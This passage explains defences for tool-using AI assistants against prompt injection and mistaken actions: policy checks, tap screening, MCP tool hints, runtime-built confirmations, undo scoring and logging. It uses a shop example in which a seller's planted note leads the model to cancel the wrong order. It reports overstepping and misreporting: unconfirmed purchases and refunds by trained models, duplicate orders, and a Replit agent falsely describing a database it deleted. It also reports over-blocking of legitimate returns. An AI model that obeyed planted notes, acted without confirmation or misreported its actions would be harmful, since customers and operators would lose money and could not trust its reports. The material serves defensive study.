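Like a fixed plan, a policy can't always be complete from the start, for example when a user asks an assistant to do whatever is in Alice's email. Progent therefore allows a model to propose new rules after a tool result. That model may be reading an attacker's text, so Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be satisfied. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, the solver tests whether

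A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old)

If this holds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the new policy is an expansion and needs approval. If the note leads the model to propose a rule for order 1057, the solver will classify the proposal as an expansion, whatever reasons the model gives. On AgentDojo, the injection benchmark, only 6% of updates were expansions.

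These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| None | 39.9% |
| Policy written from the request and never updated | 2.5% |
| Policy updated, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Updating the policy helped even when nobody reviewed the expansions, presumably because most updates removed permissions the task didn't need. Denying every expansion automatically was even safer, but it can prevent the assistant from finishing a task like the one in Alice's email.

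The rules help less when the model already resists injection, but with Claude Sonnet 4 they still reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi and colleagues report that assistants completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it, though slightly fewer with some models.

On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules stopped these attacks too, because a person had decided which tools to trust.

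Progent assumes that the user is honest. If a customer asks for a refund on order 1401, the model may write a rule that permits that refund, so the shop still needs the ownership check in `issue_refund`. Progent also cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, so the seller can still provoke a cancellation by writing "Monday".

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on correct and complete policies, which are difficult for people to write. It also warns that hostile text in a tool result could cause an update that loosens the rules. The solver addresses part of this objection, but it can detect only that a policy has become looser. Someone still has to decide whether the user's task justifies the change, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve the wrong change.

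### MobileGrail: judging taps on a screen

An assistant that operates a phone requests a tap at a screen position rather than a named action such as `issue_refund` with an order number. A schema can confirm that the position is on the screen, but not that the tap is appropriate, since tapping "Confirm" can be right in one conversation and disastrous in another. Rules like Progent's don't work well for such assistants, which the paper leaves to future research.

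In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) trained a small model to judge each tap before it happens. The model receives the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps. It also keeps a running record of what the user authorized and what the assistant has done. The model can run on the phone, so private screens don't have to go to a cloud service.

In one example, the user wants to send money to someone, and the assistant looks up that person's number in WhatsApp at step 2. At step 6 the assistant selects a different recipient. MobileGrail may block from that point on, and must block by step 9, when a tap on "Confirm" would send the money. The researchers train it to recognise the harmful step separately from the earlier steps at which stopping is already justified, because a model may otherwise learn that merely opening a payment app is dangerous.

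MobileGrail was tested on 210 sequences that end in a violation. Each has a harmless counterpart that performs the same kind of operation with the user's permission.

| Model that checks the taps | Violations recognised and blocked | Violations allowed | Harmless tasks blocked at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileGrail, 2 billion parameters | 76.2% | 20.3% | 15.7% |
| The same base model without the training | 64.5% | 34.1% | 75.7% |
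| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 95.5% | 3.4% | 7.6% |

A row's first two figures leave out a few violations because a model can block a step without labelling it unsafe. MobileGrail also intervened before the evidence justified it in 5.2% of the violation events.

The training clearly improved the small model, but interrupting one harmless task in six or seven is still a lot. If an attacker interfered with 10 of 1,000 payments, MobileGrail would, at these rates, stop about eight of the ten and interrupt about 155 of the other 990, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real. Ordinary payments may cause fewer false alarms than the benchmark's harmless tasks, which are designed to resemble the violations.

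A false alarm also doesn't have to end the task, because the assistant receives an explanation and can try again. When MobileGrail supervised an assistant on another benchmark of 110 tasks, completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 and fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because the benchmark counts an attack that MobileGrail interrupts as a partial success.

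MobileGrail did much worse without the record of what the user had authorized. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 35 pairs of identical actions, where the user had authorized only one action in each pair. A version of MobileGrail with the full record judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs, but in only 7 without the part that lists what the user authorized. Even with the full record, it misjudged at least one action in more than a third of the pairs, which shows that judging whether an action fits a request is much harder than checking a schema.

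The check also takes time. A compressed version running on a phone needed a median of 4.7 seconds per step, during which the screen may change again.

### When nobody has written the rule

If the shop adds a fourth tool, `change_address`, and the developer forgets to write a rule for it, the system's default determines what happens.

| System | Who writes the rules | With no rule for the new tool |
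| --- | --- | --- |
| IORails | The developer declares the tools and schemas | Blocks calls until the developer declares the tool |
| Maestro | The developer writes the conditions | Doesn't restrict the tool by the conversation's state |
| Progent | A model writes rules for each request, and people can add permanent ones | Blocks the call |
| RV4Chatbot | The developer writes rules in a formal language | Lets the action run |

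If the shop blocks every call that no rule covers, some customers won't be able to change their address, but the shop will hear about the problem. If it allows those calls instead, it may not discover that a rule is missing until a parcel has gone to a stranger.

But denying by default doesn't correct a rule that is too broad. In Progent, permanent rules take priority over those written for a single request. If the shop permanently allows `change_address` for every order, Progent won't check the narrower rule from the customer's message. The shop would do better to permanently allow only harmless lookups and let the customer's request determine which address may change.

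MobileGrail's rules come from 2,239 recorded tasks that a larger model labelled, with simulated apps confirming which actions caused harm. Developers therefore have no list of rules to check for gaps. MobileGrail recognised and blocked 76.0% of violations on apps that weren't part of its training, compared with 76.7% on familiar apps, which is encouraging for a shop with an unusual app. But when it misses a violation, the developer can't fix the problem by adding one line, and may have to collect new examples and retrain the model.

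## Confirming, recording and undoing actions

A call to cancel the black pair can pass every automatic check even though the customer meant the brown pair. The shop can still ask her to confirm the call before running it, or undo it afterwards. Which of these is worth doing depends on what the tool does.

### Three kinds of effect

Some tools only read, some make a change that the shop can reverse, and some make a change that it can't. With `change_address` added, the shop's tools might sort like this:

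| Tool | Effect | Can the shop take it back? | Sensible default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `get_order` | Reads only | It changes nothing | Run it without asking |
| `change_address` | Reversible change | Yes, until the parcel leaves | Run it, then show the new address and a way to restore the old one |
| `cancel_order` | Treat as irreversible | Only if the shoes are still in stock | Ask first |
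| `issue_refund` | Irreversible change | Only by charging the customer again | Ask first |

Even a read-only tool can bring private data or a note planted by a seller into the model's prompt. A label that marks an action as reversible can also go out of date within minutes, since the shop can't correct an address once the courier has the parcel.

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) separates the last two groups by consequence. It labels sending an email as destructive because the recipients will have read it, even though sending only adds a message to the sender's mailbox. It labels moving a calendar event as an ordinary write because someone can move it back.

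### Labels from tool providers

The shop's developers can label their own tools, but the label on the courier's tracking tool comes from the courier. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can attach four hints to each tool. A March post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains them and the values that apply when a server leaves them out:

| Hint | What it tells the client | If missing |
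| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether a change can destroy something instead of only adding to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside systems or people | true |

The defaults assume the worst, which is sensible because many servers supply no hints. But clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

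"Destructive" is narrower here than in Kovalenko and Redchych's scheme. Sending an email only adds a message, so a server could correctly set `destructiveHint` to false. A client that required confirmation only for destructive calls would then send the email without it.

A dishonest server can also mark a tool as read-only when the tool actually deletes files. The criminal who took over the courier's server could rewrite the hints as easily as the description. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for the protocol's C# development kit, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on an untrusted server's hints.

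Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. A cautious client could accept warnings but ignore reassurances. An extra question does little harm if an unknown server labels its tool destructive, and the client should still ask if the server labels the tool read-only.

Even accurate labels describe each tool separately, so they don't show the risks of combining tools. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alone, but if the assistant can also read strangers' web pages and send messages, an attacker can use it to steal the email. The March post recommends network controls or sandboxing for a guarantee against such leaks.

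### Teaching a small model to ask first

Kovalenko and Redchych tried to train small models to ask users for confirmation. They built a simulated office with 18 tools for email, contacts, meetings and tasks. Each tool's definition specifies its effect, whether repeating it is harmless, and what it reads and writes. A program replays the model's calls and checks that the task is complete, that nothing else has changed, and that the user confirmed every destructive call beforehand.

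Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. The researchers left its original weights alone and trained a small set of additional ones to reproduce correct conversations. They used 5,976 conversations from the simulated office and about 15,000 public examples of tool use. The main version, trained after they had removed misleading refusals from the public examples, did much better than the original:

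| Test | Tasks | Original model | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar kinds of office task | 498 | 52.6% | 99.2% |
| Office tasks with new kinds of request and irrelevant tools | 775 | 51.7% | 81.5% |
| An online shop with unfamiliar tools | 547 | 74.4% | 82.6% |

In some of the new office tasks, the user gives a first name that matches two contacts. The assistant must ask which one the user means before it changes anything, and it fails the task if it guesses, even correctly. Every version of Qwen3-4B, including the original, scored 0% on these tasks. One trained version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting tasks.

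The training conversations contained no choice between two people with the same name, so this result doesn't prove that a small model can't learn to ask. The researchers also tried a second stage of training on pairs of correct and incorrect responses, using three methods to discourage the incorrect ones. None of these methods taught the model to ask, and none beat extra training on correct examples alone in any test on new tasks. The researchers conclude that the model needs training examples in which asking is the correct response. Larger models had the same weakness to a lesser degree when tested on SABENCH's ambiguous requests.

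In the online shop, the original model made seven purchases, cancellations or refunds without confirmation. The main trained version made 24, even though it completed more tasks. It seems to have learned to link confirmation to the names of the office tools. With each tool's effect written into its description and some tools renamed during training, the number fell to 19, though the drop may be due to chance. Another version, trained to decline requests that the available tools couldn't handle, made 64 of these unconfirmed changes.

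In one conversation, a trained model bought the right item after a proper confirmation. The simulated user then complained about the wording of the reply, and the model placed the order twice more. A developer who looked only at the success rates would have missed the duplicate orders. Enforcing confirmation in the application's code is safer than relying on what the model has learned.

### POLAR: blocking what can't be undone

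Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use ordinary code to block calls that are hard to reverse. A person first records how each tool's effect could be undone. Before a tool changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1:

- An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in that entry.
- A change that is reversible under some condition also scores w, but only while the condition holds.
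- A partial remedy scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss represents a lasting cost such as a fee.
- Using up something irreplaceable, or reaching an outside party, scores 0.

A sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. Suppose the shop is 95% confident that a new order would make up for a cancellation, with a loss of 0.10. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10), or 0.855, so the cancellation may run. If the same plan also emails the seller, its score drops to 0, so POLAR blocks it.

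The researchers tested six models on the three areas of τ²-bench, with 150 attempted runs for each combination. POLAR raised the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and area. These are the results for the two models that gained most on airline tasks and the two that lost:

| Model | Airline, no block | Airline, POLAR | Retail, no block | Retail, POLAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
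| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | 0.541 | 0.383 | 0.173 |

On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are a normal part of a shop's work. It blocked 150 attempts by gpt-oss-120B to return items.

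The airline gains may have little to do with POLAR's search for a way to undo a change. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B, the researchers removed every entry that could make an airline change count as reversible, so POLAR blocked nearly all changes. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Presumably a weak model makes so many bad changes that blocking nearly all its changes helps.

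The scores measure completed tasks and are weak evidence about harm. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or legitimate, and Kang and colleagues didn't run the undo sequences to see whether they worked. POLAR does record a readable reason for each refusal, and it makes no extra model calls.

It also has a mode that asks the user instead of refusing, but the researchers withheld its results because their records conflicted. In this mode, the software checks for approval by looking for words such as "ok", "sure" and "please" in the user's last three messages. A customer who wrote "Can you please check my refund?" might therefore approve a call she has never seen.

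### A confirmation built from the call

Suppose the customer has chosen the black pair. The shop could let the model write the confirmation, or have the runtime build it from the call:

| Who writes it | What the customer reads |
| --- | --- |
| The model | "I'll take care of the shoes for you. Shall I go ahead?" |
| The runtime | "Cancel order 1041 (black shoes) and refund $80.00 to the card you paid with? Order 1057 (brown shoes) will not change." |

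If the model has confused the two orders, she can't tell from its question. A more specific question could be worse, because the model might write "Cancel the black pair?" while requesting the cancellation of order 1057.

The runtime avoids this mismatch because it takes the order number from the call and looks up the rest:

```python
order = await shop.get(call.order_id, session.customer_id)
question = (f"Cancel order {order.id} ({order.item}) "
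            f"and refund ${order.refund_due:.2f}?")
```

If the model requests order 1057, the customer sees "brown shoes" in the confirmation question and can say no. The item's name should come from the shop's own catalogue, since an outside seller could put misleading text in a listing. The question should also mention any other effects the shop can calculate. For example, if cancelling the black pair ends a two-pair discount, the line about the brown pair should give its new price.

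The MCP specification recommends showing a tool's inputs to the user before the call, so that the user can catch an accidental or malicious data leak. But a customer who doesn't know her order numbers can't tell from `{"order_id": "1041"}` which order the call is for. As of March, no MCP client displayed the tool hints in its approval prompts.

### Running exactly what she approved

The confirmation protects the customer only if the application runs the action the customer confirmed. A carelessly written application would call the model again after the customer says yes and run whatever cancellation it outputs. The model might now write 1057 instead, either by mistake or because a seller's note has since entered the prompt.

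The runtime should instead store the call before it asks:

```json
{
  "confirmation": "cf_7",
  "tool": "cancel_order",
  "order_id": "1041",
  "customer_id": "48213",
  "refund": "80.00",
  "expires": "10:15"
}
```

The "Yes" button sends back only `cf_7`. The shop's server checks that this customer is still signed in and that the confirmation is unused and hasn't expired. Then it runs the stored call without using the model. If the refund due has changed, the server instead shows the new amount for the customer to confirm.

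Her approval doesn't replace the other checks. The parcel may have shipped while she was deciding, so the database still has to check the order's status when it makes the change. Her approval also can't authorize a refund on someone else's order.

Typed answers are harder to interpret than button clicks. "Yes, and has the other one shipped?" is probably consent, but "Yes, I was wondering about that" may not be. If the shop doesn't use a button, it should keep only one confirmation open at a time and ask again if the reply is unclear.

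### How often to ask

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification says that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. But according to the MCP project's post, developers of autonomous assistants treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. GitHub offers a read-only mode, so there are no changes to confirm, and about 17% of users turn it on.

The post doesn't measure how often people approve requests without reading them. A high approval rate wouldn't show that they do, because if 98 of 100 requests are correct, a careful reader also approves 98. The share of wrong requests that people reject is a more useful measure. The shop could estimate it with volunteers and test accounts by substituting a different order in a few confirmations.

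The simulated user in Kovalenko and Redchych's experiments confirms every proposal it recognises, including wrong ones, like a person who confirms without reading. In one example, the model was supposed to reply to someone's email but found that this person had never written. It proposed replying to somebody else, the simulated user agreed, and the email went out. Any record of the conversation would show that the user had confirmed the action.

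Extra questions can make real people behave more like this. Suppose ten of the shop's 1,000 cancellations and refunds in a month would be wrong. If only these steps need confirmation and customers catch 80% of the mistakes, two get through. If the shop also asks before every lookup, and bored customers then catch only 40%, six get through. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how asking about harmless steps can make customers less careful when they confirm a refund.

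Asking too rarely causes problems, but so does being cautious about everything. The most careful version of Qwen3-4B in the online shop made only five unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds, but it completed 67.1% of the tasks, compared with 83.7% for a version with the same amount of training on correct examples.

The shop can ask fewer questions without losing protection. One confirmation can cover both the cancellation and its refund, because the customer thinks of them as a single decision. If she writes "Cancel order 1041 and refund my card, no need to ask", she has already supplied most of what the confirmation would contain. The shop might then skip the confirmation for that order, provided the refund is the full amount she paid. It shouldn't treat her words as permission to skip confirmations for the rest of the conversation.

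### Drafts and delays

The assistant can also prepare a change and leave the last step to the customer. NVIDIA suggests doing this with a filled-in form. For a refund, the assistant could fill in the order number, the reason and the amount, and the customer would submit the form from her own browser.

If the shop handles all refunds this way, the assistant doesn't need `issue_refund`. A planted note could still lead the assistant to fill in the form with wrong values, but no money would move unless the customer submitted it. For emails, the assistant can save a draft instead of sending the message. The assistant must say clearly that the work is unfinished, because a customer who reads "Your refund is ready" may close the page without submitting the form.

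A delay can make a change reversible for a while. An email program that lets people undo a sent message typically holds it back for a few seconds. The shop could hold each refund for ten minutes and show a "Stop" button. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Delaying the cancellation itself would be a poor choice, because the courier might collect the parcel during the wait.

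### Compensating actions

If a change can't be reversed, the shop may still be able to offset it with a new action, called a compensating action.

| Mistake | Compensating action | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shop refunded $80 that it didn't owe | Charge the customer $80 | She may object, or her card may decline the charge |
| The shop cancelled the wrong order | Place a new order | A later delivery, or no shoes in her size |
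| The assistant emailed a customer's address to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete it | The stranger may already have read or copied it |

Nobody can reliably take back a sent message. A correction can limit the damage, but the recipient still has the original.

Programmers have long used a pattern called a saga for work with several steps. Each step has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs these actions in reverse order. Kang and colleagues describe two recent language-model systems that use similar ideas. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, and STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate undo agent.

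Undoing the steps in reverse also protects the shop. If it mistakenly cancelled a customer's shoe order and then refunded her $80, it should charge her the $80 again, with her agreement, before reinstating the order. Otherwise, it could send the shoes and then find that her card is declined.

A compensating action is also a tool call, so it can fail, run twice or go to the wrong customer. It needs its own idempotency key and authorization. It may also need a more dangerous tool than the original action did, as when reversing a mistaken refund means charging the customer's card. An assistant that can charge cards could do more harm to customers than one that can only refund them, so the shop should probably leave new charges to its staff.

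### What a log must hold

To correct a mistake, the shop first has to find out what happened. NVIDIA's security guidelines list five things to record. For the cancellation of order 1041, they might be:

| What to record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The text that triggered the action | The model's output requesting `cancel_order` as `call_2` |
| The parsed call and its arguments | `cancel_order` with order number 1041 |
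| The authorization information | Customer 48213, when and how she signed in, when the session expires, and what it permits |
| The call to the outside system and its result | A database update that changed one order from "packed" to "cancelled" |
| What went back into the prompt | `{"status": "cancelled"}` |

The shop needs the last item to discover the seller's attack, though it is easy to leave out. The log entry for the cancellation of order 1057 looks legitimate, and only the entry for the earlier `get_order` call shows the seller's note entering the prompt. The shop can't rely on asking the model afterwards why it cancelled the order, because the answer may be false, as was the Replit agent's account of the database it deleted.

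The shop should also log the exact confirmation message that the customer read, the message's identifier and her answer. Before changing an address or any other value, it should log the old value, which it would need to undo the change. Logging the versions of the model, the flow and the tool definitions helps developers reproduce errors.

When a tool calls other services, their records may be in several places. In notes on its July 2026 release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes trace data that joins these records into a single tree, including any downstream calls a server makes. This should help the shop follow a tracking request through the courier's systems if those systems report their calls.

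NVIDIA warns that such detailed logs can contain personal data, passwords and access keys, and that people who can read a log may see records they aren't allowed to open at the source. It suggests removing sensitive data before it is logged, encrypting the logs and restricting access to them.

Passwords and access keys never need to be in the log. But if the shop also removes all free text, it will delete the seller's note and with it the explanation for the cancellation. The shop could keep the full text in a separate log that only a few investigators can open, and put order numbers and results in the ordinary log. It shouldn't delete the full text too soon, because a customer may not notice a wrong cancellation until the pair she wanted doesn't arrive.
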